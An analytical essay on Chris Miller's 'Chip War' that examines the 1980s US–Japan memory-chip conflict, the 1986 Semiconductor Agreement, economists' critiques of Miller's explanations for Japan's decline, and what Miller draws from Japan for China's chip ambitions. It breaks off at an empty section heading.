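# Chris Miller's Chip War on the US–Japan chip conflict and its lessons for China

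## What does Chip War say happened between the American and Japanese chip industries?

*Chip War*, published by Scribner on October 4, 2022, is a history of the semiconductor industry by Chris Miller, an economic historian at Tufts University's Fletcher School. It runs from the invention of the transistor in 1947 to the present contest between the United States and China. Parts III and IV, "Leadership Lost?" and "America Resurgent," cover an earlier contest with Japan, whose firms took most of the world market for memory chips in the 1980s and lost it in the 1990s. Much of today's argument about China's chip industry draws on those chapters.

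### The product they fought over

Semiconductors such as silicon conduct electricity only under certain conditions, so engineers can use them to make transistors, which are switches with no moving parts. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon containing many transistors. Logic chips process data, and memory chips store it. American and Japanese firms competed mostly over one kind of memory chip, dynamic random access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is currently using.

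DRAM stores each bit, a one or a zero, as the presence or absence of charge in a capacitor. Capacitors leak, so a transistor next to each one repeatedly recharges it, which is why the memory is called "dynamic." Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, devised this design in the 1960s, and the California startup Intel began selling a DRAM chip in 1970. Miller explains in *Chip War* that Intel's founders chose memory because the same DRAM chip would work in many kinds of machines, while a logic chip of that period had to be tailored to one device, such as a calculator or a missile.

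Long production runs lowered the cost of each chip and left customers little to compare except price and reliability. Competition started over every few years because each new generation of chips held about four times as much data as the last, going from 16K (roughly 16,000 bits) to 64K and then 256K.

### How Japan pulled ahead

Miller begins the Japanese story well before the conflict, with American help. The US government wanted a prosperous ally in Asia, and American firms licensed their inventions to Japanese ones. In New York in 1953, Sony co-founder Akio Morita secured a license to make transistors from AT&T, whose laboratory had invented them. Sony then put them into radios and sold the radios to Americans. Miller contrasts this with the Soviet Union, where the minister in charge of microelectronics ordered his engineers to copy stolen chips, which kept them permanently a few years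 behind. Japanese firms learned as customers and partners of people who were willing to teach them. Sony even helped Texas Instruments, one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, get through Japan's bureaucracy to open a plant there.

For a long time, the two countries seemed to have a comfortable division of labor, with Americans inventing chips and the Japanese finding clever things to put them in. Silicon Valley engineers called Japan the country of "click, click," after the cameras that Japanese visitors brought to chip conferences, mocking them as copiers. But Sony's 1979 Walkman, which contained five integrated circuits, was harder to dismiss as copying.

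In 1980, Richard Anderson, an executive who helped decide which chips the computer maker Hewlett-Packard bought, presented test results in Washington. His staff had been testing DRAMs from three Japanese and three American suppliers. None of the Japanese firms' chips had a failure rate above 0.02 percent in the first thousand hours of use. The best American firm's rate was 0.09 percent and the worst firm's was 0.26 percent. Even the best American supplier's chips therefore failed at least four and a half times as often, though they cost about the same and did the same job. Most American chip vendors ignored Anderson for another five years, according to *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir*, an account from the HP Memory Project, a site devoted to the company's history. By then Japanese firms had beaten every American firm to a producible 64K chip, in 1981, and to the 256K chip.

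American executives had another explanation, which was cheating. Charlie Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, and Jerry Sanders, who ran Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), complained of stolen secrets, a closed home market, subsidies and cheap loans. Miller goes through the charges and usually sets a reply beside each one:

- **Theft.** The FBI did catch Hitachi employees buying industrial secrets in a 1982 sting, but there were few documented cases, and Silicon Valley firms had always watched, copied and sued one another.
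- **The home market.** Japan limited American chip sales until 1974. After the quotas went, Japanese companies still bought few chips from Silicon Valley, although Japan accounted for a quarter of world consumption.
- **Subsidy.** In 1976 the Japanese government set up the VLSI Program, a research consortium of rival chipmakers, and paid about half its budget. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was meanwhile giving out grants in the United States.

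The Reserve Bank of India's review of *Chip War* summarizes the conflict in this part of the book as a competition that became, in a way, unfair. In the book, that is mainly the executives' view.

Unlike the other complaints, the one about capital later becomes part of Miller's own argument. Sanders said his Japanese rivals borrowed at 6 or 7 percent while he paid 18 percent "on a good day." Japanese firms carried more debt than American ones and still borrowed at lower rates, and they kept building factories through years of thin profits. Principus' *Chris Miller* reproduces the book's spending figures in a set of extracts. In the decade to 1984, annual capital spending on semiconductors rose from 1.5 billion yen to 80 billion at Hitachi, from 3 billion to 75 billion at Toshiba, and from 3.5 billion to 110 billion at NEC. In 1985 Japanese companies accounted for 46 percent of the world's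 capital spending on semiconductors and American companies for 35 percent. Five years after the 64K chip came out, Intel, which had created the commercial DRAM business, held 1.7 percent of the DRAM market.

The Japanese lead spread to the machines that make chips. Lithography is the step in which light, shining through a patterned mask, prints the outline of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. At the start of the 1980s, the leading maker of lithography machines was GCA, a Massachusetts company whose "stepper" exposed a wafer one small area at a time. GCA bought its lenses from the Japanese camera maker Nikon until its chief executive, Milt Greenberg, decided to drop Nikon as a supplier. Nikon then acquired a GCA machine, took it apart, and built its own. Before IBM switched to Nikon's steppers, it hoped each of its machines would run for 75 hours between stoppages, while Nikon's customers were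 averaging ten times that.

Academics had elaborate theories about why Japanese conglomerates manufactured better than American startups, Miller writes in *Chip War*, but the "mundane reality" was that Nikon listened to its customers and GCA did not. SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes a line from the same chapter about GCA's attitude: "buy what we build and don't bother us." By the end of the 1980s, Japanese firms supplied 70 percent of the world's lithography equipment and American firms 21 percent, although the technology came from a US military laboratory. In 1986, Japan had overtaken the United States in the number of chips produced.

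### The American response

Sporck, Sanders and Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel and co-invented the integrated circuit, had spent years trying to put each other out of business, but now they lobbied together through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Sanders called chips the "crude oil of the 1980s," meaning that a country without its own supply would be at the mercy of foreign suppliers.

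Free-market economists in Washington were unmoved. One in the Reagan administration supposedly asked what the difference was between potato chips and computer chips. The Pentagon listened more closely, because since the 1970s it had planned to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops with better electronics. A task force on which Noyce served argued that American forces depended on superior technology, above all electronics, and that leadership in electronics depended on semiconductors. It warned that the United States would soon be buying its best semiconductors abroad.

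The industry got some of what it wanted from Congress. Lawmakers cut the capital gains tax from 49 to 28 percent, and a looser rule let pension funds invest in venture capital. Money then poured into venture capital firms. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gave chip designs legal protection against copying. None of these changes affected the price of DRAM, which had become the industry's most urgent problem by the middle of the decade. The article *High Price DRAMs* (1989) describes how the shortage of 1984 set off a rush to build factories, especially in Japan. By mid-1985, chips that had cost $5 were selling for 25 cents. American firms blamed oversupply, but they also accused Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home-market price.

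With tariffs threatened, Tokyo signed the 1986 Semiconductor Agreement that September. Miller describes it briefly, as a deal in which Japan put quotas on its DRAM exports to the United States. The agreement itself worked mainly through prices, and its terms matter for what came later:

- The United States suspended its pending dumping cases. In return, Japanese firms undertook not to sell DRAMs, or a second type of memory chip called EPROMs, in the American market below "fair market values" that the US Commerce Department calculated for each company from its costs.
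- Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, MITI, agreed to monitor costs and prices on exports to other countries too, so that cheap chips would not simply travel by another route.
- Japan promised to help foreign firms sell more chips in its home market. A side letter, secret at the time, recorded the American industry's expectation of a share slightly above 20 percent within five years.

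Six months later Washington decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese imports, including computers, television sets and power tools. He left chips off the list because American computer makers needed them.

Miller is unimpressed by the agreement. It reduced the supply of DRAM and raised prices worldwide, which hurt American computer makers and earned more money for the Japanese producers it was supposed to restrain. Most American chip firms were already leaving the memory business, so few remained to benefit from the higher prices.

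The other big initiative was SEMATECH, a research consortium that leading American chipmakers and the Defense Department created in 1987 and funded equally. The idea came partly from Japan, where the government had gotten rival companies to do research together. American chipmakers hardly spoke to the companies that built their machines. These toolmakers complained that chipmakers would not reveal what they were working on, and chipmakers complained that the machines broke. One employee estimated that Intel's equipment ran only 30 percent of the time in the late 1980s.

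Noyce came out of semi-retirement to lead the SEMATECH consortium and put 51 percent of its funding into lithography. He told Congress in 1989 that people might judge SEMATECH largely by whether it saved the American stepper makers, and by that test it failed. The consortium gave GCA contracts for advanced equipment, but chipmakers had grown used to tools from Nikon, Canon and the Dutch firm ASML and did not want to depend on a supplier that might not survive. Noyce died in 1990. GCA's owner announced in 1993 that it would sell or close the company, and closed it after finding no rescuer.

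### The reversal

If the agreement did little good and SEMATECH's largest bet failed, something else must explain the American recovery. Miller argues that American firms beat the Japanese DRAM giants "not by replicating them but by innovating around them." He supports this with three companies, only one of which is an American firm that stayed in DRAM.

Ward and Joe Parkinson, twin brothers from Idaho, started Micron in 1978 with money from local investors. The most important was Jack Simplot, who had become a billionaire by selling potatoes to McDonald's. The brothers entered the DRAM market just as Japanese firms were taking it over. Simplot knew little about chip physics but understood commodities, and Micron treated memory as one. Ward Parkinson focused on designs that were cheap to make, and joked that an early product was by far the worst on the market "but by far the least expensive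 to produce."

Miller writes in *Chip War* that Micron barely survived. In 1981 it had enough cash for two weeks of payroll, and in a later slump it laid off half its workers and cut the pay of the rest. But it kept up with Toshiba and Fujitsu in the memory capacity of its chips and undercut them on cost. Texas Instruments, the other notable American company still making DRAM, struggled to make money on it and sold that business to Micron in 1998.

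Intel left the DRAM business after its president, Andy Grove, concluded in the mid-1980s that the company could not win in the product it was known for. It already had a sideline in microprocessors, general-purpose logic chips that a customer can program for different tasks, and in 1980 it had won what looked like a small contract to supply one for IBM's first personal computer. Miller stresses how odd betting on microprocessors seemed at the time, when DRAM made up the bulk of chip sales and few people at Intel could picture microprocessors overtaking it. Grove laid off more than a quarter of the workforce and closed plants. He then required every factory to reproduce whatever process had worked best, a rule called "copy exactly," and the share of usable chips rose substantially.

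Miller adds that Intel was also lucky. The yen doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made American goods cheaper abroad, and American interest rates fell sharply over the decade, which shrank the capital gap that Sanders had complained about. Then Compaq and other firms began selling cheaper copies of IBM's machine that also used Intel's chips, which gave Intel a near-monopoly on processors for personal computers.

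The third company is Samsung, a Korean conglomerate that Lee Byung-Chul had built from a trade in dried fish and vegetables. In February 1983, after months of hesitation, he told the head of his electronics division that Samsung would make semiconductors. He was ready to spend at least $100 million. South Korea's government had promised $400 million for the industry, and the banks followed its lead.

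American chipmakers also helped Samsung. Micron, which needed cash, licensed it a 64K DRAM design and taught it many of its methods in the process. Other American companies welcomed a cheaper source of memory than Japan. Noyce told Grove that Japanese firms could not win a monopoly by selling at a loss, because the Koreans would always undercut them. Sanders said, "my enemy's enemy is my friend." By 1992 Samsung was the world's leading memory chipmaker.

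Miller writes in *Chip War* that Japan's dominance rested on an "unsustainable foundation of government-backed overinvestment." Cheap capital had paid for the new factories, but it had also led managers to focus on output more than profit. Miller therefore uses the same advantage to explain Japan's rise, in the earlier chapters, and its fall. He notes that Samsung was also a conglomerate with cheap loans and a supportive government, but distinguishes it by its lower costs and wages and its American partners.

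Miller also blames the choices of Japanese managers, who nearly all concentrated on DRAM and stayed with it when Micron and Samsung made it more cheaply. Sony, which had never invested heavily in DRAM, did well with specialized chips such as image sensors. In 1981, Toshiba factory manager Fujio Masuoka invented a memory chip that kept its data with the power off. Toshiba neglected the invention, and Miller says Intel brought it to market as flash memory. Only NEC made a serious attempt at microprocessors for personal computers, and it never came close to matching Intel.

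The United States regained first place in chip shipments in 1993. Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from about 90 percent in the late 1980s to 20 percent by 1998, the year South Korean firms became the largest producers. Miller writes that the Japanese chipmakers' position was already eroding when Japan's financial markets crashed in 1990.

### Chips and military power

Miller tells this story as part of the Cold War rather than as business history. He connects the chip rivalry to the Cold War through *The Japan That Can Say No*, a 1989 book of essays by Morita of Sony and Shintaro Ishihara, a far-right politician. Morita criticized American business for chasing short-term profit and for training lawyers while Japan trained engineers. Ishihara went much further, arguing that American missiles could not hit their targets without Japanese memory chips and that the military balance would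 change if Japan sold those chips to the Soviet Union instead.

The book caused fury in the United States, partly because American officials already had similar worries. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, published an article the same year called "High Tech Is Foreign Policy." In 1987 the CIA had asked a group of analysts to forecast Asia's future, and they saw Japan's chip industry as the beginning of a "Pax Niponica," an East Asian bloc led by Japan. Japan was then spending about 1 percent of its national income on defense and relying on American protection. Miller writes that Americans wondered why a country with first-class technology would settle for a second-class army. He describes these fears at length, but by his account Japan lost its lead in DRAM within a decade and no such bloc appeared.

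Chip War answers Ishihara in its chapter on the Gulf War. On January 17, 1991, American stealth bombers struck Baghdad with laser-guided Paveway bombs. The Paveway was a Texas Instruments weapon with a basic design from the Vietnam War, and the company had improved its electronics ever since. Aircraft with laser guidance hit thirteen times as many targets as comparable aircraft without it. Some strategists in Moscow had warned for years that precision weapons would cancel out the Soviet advantage in numbers. Moscow's strategists now watched this happen to Iraq's army, which had Soviet equipment.

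Miller concludes from this that America's unrivaled power in the 1990s and 2000s "stemmed from its resurgent dominance in computer chips," the largest causal claim in these chapters. He supports it by juxtaposing events from the same period. The American chip industry recovered as the US military succeeded on the battlefield, and Japan and the Soviet Union both faded as rivals within the same few years. Tokyo's stock market had lost half its value, and one Russian chip plant was reduced to making tiny chips for McDonald's Happy Meal toys.

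## Does the book explain Japan's decline correctly?

Japan's share of world chip sales rose for about a decade, peaked in 1988 and then fell for more than thirty years. The figures for the rise come from Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). Irwin, then an economist at the University of Chicago, had worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute with Japan. The figures for the fall come from *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, by Dan Hutcheson, a TechInsights analyst who has studied the industry since the 1970s, and from *The decline of Japan's once-formidable chip industry*, a 2021 *Fortune* newsletter by Chandler and Barrett.

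| Year | Japan's share of world chip sales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | under 30% | Irwin |
| Mid-1985 | about 45%, level with the US | Irwin |
| 1988 | 46% | Hutcheson |
| 1988 | 50% | Chandler and Barrett |
| 1994 | about 36% | Hutcheson |
| 2021 | 10% | Chandler and Barrett |

The two figures for 1988 may differ because many industry tallies leave out companies that made chips only for their own use, which raises every other company's share. The largest of the excluded companies was IBM, whose output in the mid-1980s was reputedly almost 25 percent greater than NEC's.

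Company rankings show the same rise and fall. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) lists the ten largest chip firms by revenue at ten-year intervals. Three were Japanese in 1980, five in 1990, three in 2000, two in 2010 and none in 2020.

Japan had lost about ten points by 1994 and lost roughly another 26 by 2021, so most of the fall came after the period that Miller's Japan chapters concentrate on. An explanation that works for the memory-chip contest may not work for the later decline.

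### Micron or Intel?

Kenneth Flamm, an economist at MIT and the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed *Chip War* in the *Journal of Economic History* in October 2024. He found it engaging on military rivalry but less successful as economic history. His sharpest objection to the Japan chapters is that Miller "implausibly credits" the American resurgence of the 1990s to Micron's entry into memory chips. Flamm argues that most of the sales growth at American chip companies in that decade came from other products, particularly microprocessors, microcontrollers (small processors that run a single device) and logic chips designed for one application.

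The figures support Flamm's view. Micron's sales in 1989 were $446 million, by Irwin's figures, while the American industry shipped $25.7 billion worth of semiconductors that year. Intel's revenue was seven times Micron's.

Flamm's charge is too strong as a description of the book, though. According to SuperSummary's *Part 4 Summary*, Miller's chapter on Micron does credit the company's thrift and timing with helping to reverse America's semiconductor "death spiral." But the next chapter is about Intel's move to microprocessors, which Miller treats as central to the recovery. Flamm himself complains elsewhere in the review that Miller makes Fairchild and Intel into national champions and neglects other American firms. The remaining objection is about proportion, since Micron gets a chapter and many makers of other non-memory chips get very little coverage.

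The growth of those other chips also helps to explain Japan's decline. Irwin reports that from 1988 to 1992 the memory market grew by about 7 percent a year, while the market for microprocessors and related devices grew by more than 20 percent a year. Over four years at those rates, the memory market would grow by about 31 percent and the other market would double. Japanese firms could therefore have kept their whole share of the memory market and still lost share in the industry as a whole.

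### Was there any dumping?

Flamm also objects that Miller says little about the effects of trade policy. Economists have studied these effects in some detail, beginning with the accusation that led to the 1986 Semiconductor Agreement.

The US Commerce Department found dumping, with average margins of 20.75 percent for 64K DRAMs and, in a preliminary ruling, 39.68 percent for 256K and larger ones. But these margins measure the gap between a chip's American price and a "fair value" that officials constructed from its costs plus a profit of at least 8 percent. If a chip's total cost is $1.00, its fair value is at least $1.08, so a company that sells it for $1.05 is dumping even though it makes a profit. Only one Japanese firm supplied profit data on 64K DRAMs that the department could verify for the first half of 1985. Irwin found that this firm had earned more than the 8 percent minimum, and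 that the department used the firm's profit rate to calculate the other firms' fair values. Andrew Dick, a UCLA economist who published a comment on Irwin's study, saw little economic evidence of sales below cost.

Weak demand explains much of the price collapse. A shorter paper by Irwin, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), cites a federal study that attributed three-quarters of American companies' lost revenue in 1985 to falling demand and a quarter to lost market share. American shipments of small computers had grown fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then dropped by 8 percent. Imports from Japan were also shrinking, with 64K DRAMs falling from 29.3 percent of American consumption in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985.

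Once a chip factory exists, making one more chip costs very little, so companies keep producing in a slump and let the price drop. They also keep producing because experience lowers their costs. Bown and Wang cite an estimate by Irwin and Peter Klenow that the cost of making a DRAM fell by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled.

Irwin reports that Japanese firms suffered losses and layoffs similar to those in the United States, so some of them presumably sold below their full costs in 1985. But American firms were also losing money on their chips, and neither side's losses prove a plan to drive anyone out of business. In March 1987, the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong for less than the fair values, and American negotiators presented the invoices. This embarrassed Tokyo, which had denied that such sales were taking place, but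 a price below a constructed fair value could still be profitable.

### What the agreement did

Miller says briefly that the agreement raised prices and rewarded the companies it was aimed at, and economists found the same. DRAM prices normally fall steeply after a new chip comes out, but the price of the 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the rise to a surge in demand for computers and to production cuts that MITI had urged on Japanese firms. He points out that EPROMs also had price floors under the agreement but saw no similar jump in price, because American companies had never left that market and Japanese firms could not push up the price.

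Japanese producers made an estimated $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAMs in 1988, which they could spend on research and better products. Only two American companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, still sold DRAMs on the open market and benefited from the higher prices. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Miller attributes Micron's survival to cheap designs and stubbornness, but trade policy also helped. Micron had filed the first DRAM dumping complaint in June 1985.

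Computer makers paid for this through higher chip prices. Irwin quotes a rough estimate by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American chip producers gained $260 million and foreign producers $835 million. The higher prices also did not bring American firms back into DRAM. Seven of them, including IBM and Intel, backed a joint venture, U.S. Memories, in 1989, but it collapsed within months for lack of money and committed customers.

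South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, probably gained more lasting benefits from it. Irwin concludes, as do Bown and Wang, that high prices made it easier for Samsung and other Korean firms to enter the market. Because of the learning curve, a newcomer's first chips are its most expensive to make, so high prices would have helped it sell them without ruinous losses. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999. However, Samsung had committed itself to chips three years before the agreement, and Korean firms also had subsidized credit. Neither study separates the effect of the agreement from these advantages.

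The agreement's other half, on access to the Japanese market, had a clearer result. Foreign companies held 8.5 percent of that market just before the agreement and 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. Irwin thinks the likely reasons were pressure from MITI and a larger American presence in Japan, and finds little evidence that Japanese buyers had simply come to need more of what Americans made. Miller says that Japan bought about a quarter of the world's chips in an earlier period. If that was still true, the shift of almost 12 percentage points in Japan equaled around three points of the world market. That is a noticeable part of the share Japan had lost by 1994, but far too little to explain the whole decline.

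### SEMATECH after Noyce

The evidence on SEMATECH is harder to interpret. Flamm points out that Miller ends its story with Noyce's death in 1990, three years into a history of more than twenty. Miller does follow GCA to its closure in 1993. SEMATECH later helped coordinate research across the industry that aimed to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. Innovation sped up after 1994, and chip prices fell at unprecedented rates.

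Bown and Wang say only that the consortium received mixed reviews. The timing is also a problem, because by Miller's account the United States regained first place in chip shipments in 1993, before the acceleration that Flamm describes. SEMATECH's later work therefore cannot explain how the Americans caught up, though it might help explain why their lead grew.

### Did Japan overinvest?

In *Chip War*, Miller attributes Japan's decline to "government-backed overinvestment." The investment is well documented. Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese chip firms put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American firms. Irwin traces the higher Japanese rate to the firms' ties with large banks, which could own shares in them and sit on their boards. He cites research showing that Japanese companies with such ties invested more than others when cash was short.

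He is much less impressed by the government's part. MITI's VLSI research program directed $200 million to chip firms over four years, while NEC alone spent more than twice that on chip plants in 1984. The American industry association also counted tax breaks and other advantages and put the total for 1976 to 1982 at between $507 million and $2 billion, but it was building a trade case at the time. In his shorter paper, Irwin says that sympathizers of the American industry "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role.

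Heavy spending itself was probably not the mistake either. According to *Chip War*, capital spending in 1996 equaled 100 percent of sales in Taiwan's chip industry and 60 percent in South Korea's. Both countries were gaining on Japan, and they were investing at two to four times the rate that Japanese firms had in their best years. Miller also criticizes Japanese managers for putting nearly all their money into DRAM and leaving it there. This criticism is more convincing, because DRAM was where the Koreans were cheapest and where growth was slowing.

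### Did Japan lose or did America win?

In *How America outcompeted Japan*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that forecasts of American decline failed because the United States excelled at the start of the computer age, not because Japan blundered. Antitrust pressure led IBM to separate its software from its hardware in the late 1960s, which left room for companies like Microsoft, and the breakup of AT&T in 1984 opened up telecommunications. New firms could raise money on the stock market instead of selling themselves to older ones. They specialized in design and had their products made wherever in Asia it was cheapest. Japan's corporate groups, by contrast, were good at improving existing products but hard for outsiders to break into.

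Much of this fits the microprocessor story, and Irwin, a specialist, supports Frey's claim that tariffs did not win the contest. Irwin concludes that American firms did well to leave memory for microprocessors and custom chips, and that the agreement had little to do with it. Frey's evidence on antitrust is weaker, because it compares 2,271 American antitrust cases with six in Japan, and the Japanese figure covers only criminal prosecutions. Antitrust also worked against the American chip industry. IBM, America's largest chipmaker, reportedly stayed out of the open DRAM market, where Japan was beating smaller American firms, partly because it feared the antitrust authorities. It did not start selling its DRAMs to other companies until 1992.

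Hutcheson takes the opposite view from Frey. "You don't win markets, you lose them," he writes, and he lists six causes of Japan's failure:

- arrogance that came with success
- missing what was driving demand
- gaps in technology and in the workforce
- the wrong manufacturing strategy
- finance and exchange rates
- competitors' strategies

He recalls Noyce comparing the chip business to driving in fog, where Japan had the easy job of following the taillights of the car ahead. Once Japan was in front, it had nobody to follow. The image fits an industry that mastered DRAM and then missed the microprocessor. But a list of six unweighted causes is hard to test. Arrogance in particular is easy to find in any company after it has failed. The exchange rate can be checked against the dates. Japan's share kept rising until 1988 while the yen was doubling against the dollar, so any harm from the currency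 came slowly.

DRAM is the best test of Hutcheson's and Frey's explanations. Japan held 75 percent of that market in 1986, by Irwin's count, and then lost most of it. The new leaders were Korean firms selling the same kind of chip. American openness may have helped them through licenses and customers, but Japan lost in the product it knew best, so Hutcheson is more persuasive about DRAM. Frey is more persuasive about microprocessors and the software that ran on them.

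### The later decline

DRAM and the personal computer don't explain why Japan kept falling after 2000. *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, a paper from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, attributes Japan's decline to trade friction, Korean competition and a failure to adapt to the foundry model, in which one company designs a chip and another, the foundry, manufactures it. TSMC, the first foundry, opened in 1987 with $100 million from Taiwan's government. The model's growth fits the timing of the later decline. In Bown and Wang's rankings, none of the ten largest companies in 2000 was a foundry or design-only company, but by 2020 five were: four American designers and TSMC. The Stanford paper puts Japan's own technology for making logic chips at 40 nanometers, many generations behind the leaders.

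Chipmakers almost everywhere went through some of what happened to Japan's. In 2001, a leading-edge factory cost about $2 billion, and roughly three dozen companies were producing at that level. Such a factory now costs around $15 billion, and Flamm counts three companies left. He faults Miller for ignoring this growing concentration. Japan was badly placed for a leading edge with room for only three companies, because most of its chipmakers were divisions of electronics conglomerates, each with its own factories. But most American and European manufacturers also stopped competing at the leading edge, and the United States kept its position largely through companies that own no factories.

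### Which causes hold up

For the 1990s, the best-supported causes are Korean competition in DRAM and faster growth in the kinds of chips that Japanese firms had neglected. Miller covers both, though he gives Micron more space than its size warranted. Bank-supplied capital is a well-supported explanation of Japan's rise, but the claims that the government was behind most of it and that overinvestment brought the industry down are open to dispute. The importance of SEMATECH and of American trade policy is also open to dispute. The trade policy first enriched Japanese producers and probably also sped the rise of their Korean rivals. For the years after 2000, when Japan lost most of its share, the missed shift to foundries and design firms is a plausible cause, and the timing fits. However, the case for it rests on rankings and dates rather than on a detailed study like Irwin's of the 1980s.

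## What lessons for China has Miller drawn from Japan?

In the China chapters of *Chip War*, Miller presents Japan mainly as an example of success. He groups it with Taiwan and South Korea, which also broke into the more valuable parts of the chip business. In his account, the governments of all three put capital into chip companies and pressed private banks to lend. The three countries also tried to lure back engineers who had trained or worked in the United States. They partnered with foreign companies on condition that these companies shared technology or trained local workers, and played them off against one another for better terms.

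China has copied much of this. In 2014 it launched a national chip investment fund, the Big Fund, whose backers include the finance ministry and the state tobacco company. It also pressed American firms to share technology, and IBM and AMD agreed to license chip designs to Chinese partners. But Miller thinks China's purpose is different. In *Xi's strategy in the US-China chip war*, a Washington Examiner article that draws on the book, he points to the Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed to cut the imported share of China's chips from 85 percent in 2015 to 30 percent by 2025. Japan got rich as a supplier and customer of American industry, while Beijing wanted to "break free" of it.

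That makes the Soviet Union the closer precedent in one respect. Miller blames the failure of Soviet chipmaking on political meddling, dependence on military customers and the lack of an international supply chain. Politicians have meddled in China's chip industry too. A former head of a Chinese foundry told Miller that every governor wanted a chip plant in his province, which left the country with small, inefficient plants scattered across it. But China has a huge civilian market, which the Soviet Union never had. In 2017 China imported $260 billion worth of chips.

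Miller bases his argument about choke points on the present structure of the industry, not on either precedent. Choke points are steps in the supply chain that so few companies control that their governments can cut others off. The extracts in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips* give his figures for China's share around 2022: 1 percent of the world's chipmaking tools, less than 1 percent of chip-design software, and 4 percent of silicon wafers and other materials.

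His main examples are also recent. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company with more than $5 billion in government money, set out to make DRAM, and Micron accused it of using stolen technology. Washington then barred American toolmakers from supplying it, and its production stopped within months. Huawei, the telecommunications company, lost access to advanced chips in 2020 and had to sell part of its smartphone business. In this part of the argument, Miller treats Japan as a partner of the United States. It is the only other country with companies that make some of the same tools, so he reasons that Washington and Tokyo together could stop anyone anywhere from making advanced chips.

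### Market share without profit

Miller made his most direct comparison between Japan and China in a 2023 interview with the economics blogger Noah Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. When Smith asked why Japan's chip industry had fallen so far, Miller answered that its companies had pursued market share instead of profit, that hardly any of them had made money, and that this could not last. "This is an error that China is replicating today," he added.

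The logic depends on the cost of staying in the chip business. A leading chip factory goes out of date within a few years and its replacement usually costs more, so each factory has to earn much of the price of the next. In an invented example, two companies each spend $1 billion on a factory that lasts five years.

| | Company that seeks share | Company that seeks profit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per year | 100 million | 40 million |
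| Price per chip | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Running cost per chip | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Left after running costs, per year | $150 million | $220 million |
| Left after five years | $750 million | $1.1 billion |

The first company sells 71 percent of the chips and takes in slightly more revenue, but it never earns back the cost of its factory. If the next factory costs $1.5 billion, the company must raise $750 million from outside, while its rival needs $400 million. A friendly bank can cover the gap. But if a newcomer with lower costs pushes the price down to $2.50, the first company loses another third of what it was earning, and the bank has to lend more.

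This is roughly what Miller thinks happened to Japan, with Samsung and Micron as the newcomers. But his claim that hardly any Japanese firm made money is too strong, since Japanese producers earned an estimated $1.2 billion on a single generation of DRAM in 1988. The book also describes how chasing market share worked for Samsung. A Samsung executive told Miller that the DRAM business was a game of chicken, in which every company overbuilds in good times and the one that stops investing in bad times loses its place. Samsung had the capital to keep spending after others had to cut back, and its share kept growing. So pursuing share can work for a company that outlasts its rivals, and a lot depends on how patient its lenders are.

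The state is the most important lender in China. In a January 2023 talk, Miller doubted that it could keep up its level of funding, according to the summary in *"Chip War" and Its Implications for Japanese Industrial and Security Policies* (2023), from RIETI, a Japanese government research institute. He gave no estimate of when the money might run out, so the lesson is of little help in judging how long China could go on.

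Miller has since become less sure that low profits are a mistake. In *How should we measure economic power?*, a 2026 essay for his newsletter, he discusses an argument by the political scientists Stephen Brooks and Ben Vagle that profit is a better measure of a country's power than production. They reason that a company earns high profits when it can do something others can't, and that by this measure American firms dominate and China is in the second tier. Miller raises several objections to their argument.

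One possible explanation for Chinese companies' low profits is political. A Leninist party may prefer its capitalists to earn just enough to keep growing, because rich businessmen could buy influence. Low profits would then reflect a choice made in Beijing and be a poor measure of how strong Chinese companies are abroad. Another possibility is that China may be accepting losses now to win markets it can profit from later. Miller compares solar panels with batteries. Chinese solar companies built so much capacity that they turned panels into a commodity and lost money on them. In batteries, the Chinese company CATL gained know-how from its huge production volume that its competitors have not matched, and investors value it at around $300 billion, more than any carmaker except Tesla. Miller credits China's battery investments and its rules favoring local content with making CATL possible.

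Miller describes his own position as "the messy middle." He does not mention Japan's chipmakers in the essay or withdraw what he told Smith, but CATL's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that chasing output is simply a mistake. The value of high output seems to depend on whether it teaches a company something that rivals can't learn elsewhere. Japanese DRAM makers also had high output, but Samsung could learn how to make DRAM from Micron. We can't infer from one successful battery company which of these patterns Chinese chipmakers will follow.

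Miller also worries that profit may be the wrong measure in a war. In a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, he said that Apple captures 80 percent of the smartphone industry's profits, while Xiaomi, a Chinese competitor, makes as many phones but earns almost nothing. Any investor would rather own Apple, but he asked whether manufacturing output might be a better guide to geopolitical power than stock market value. Kim, a former chief economist of the US government's chip subsidy program, called the question difficult and noted that Chinese phones other than Huawei's contain surprisingly little Chinese technology.

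### Hardware protected by software

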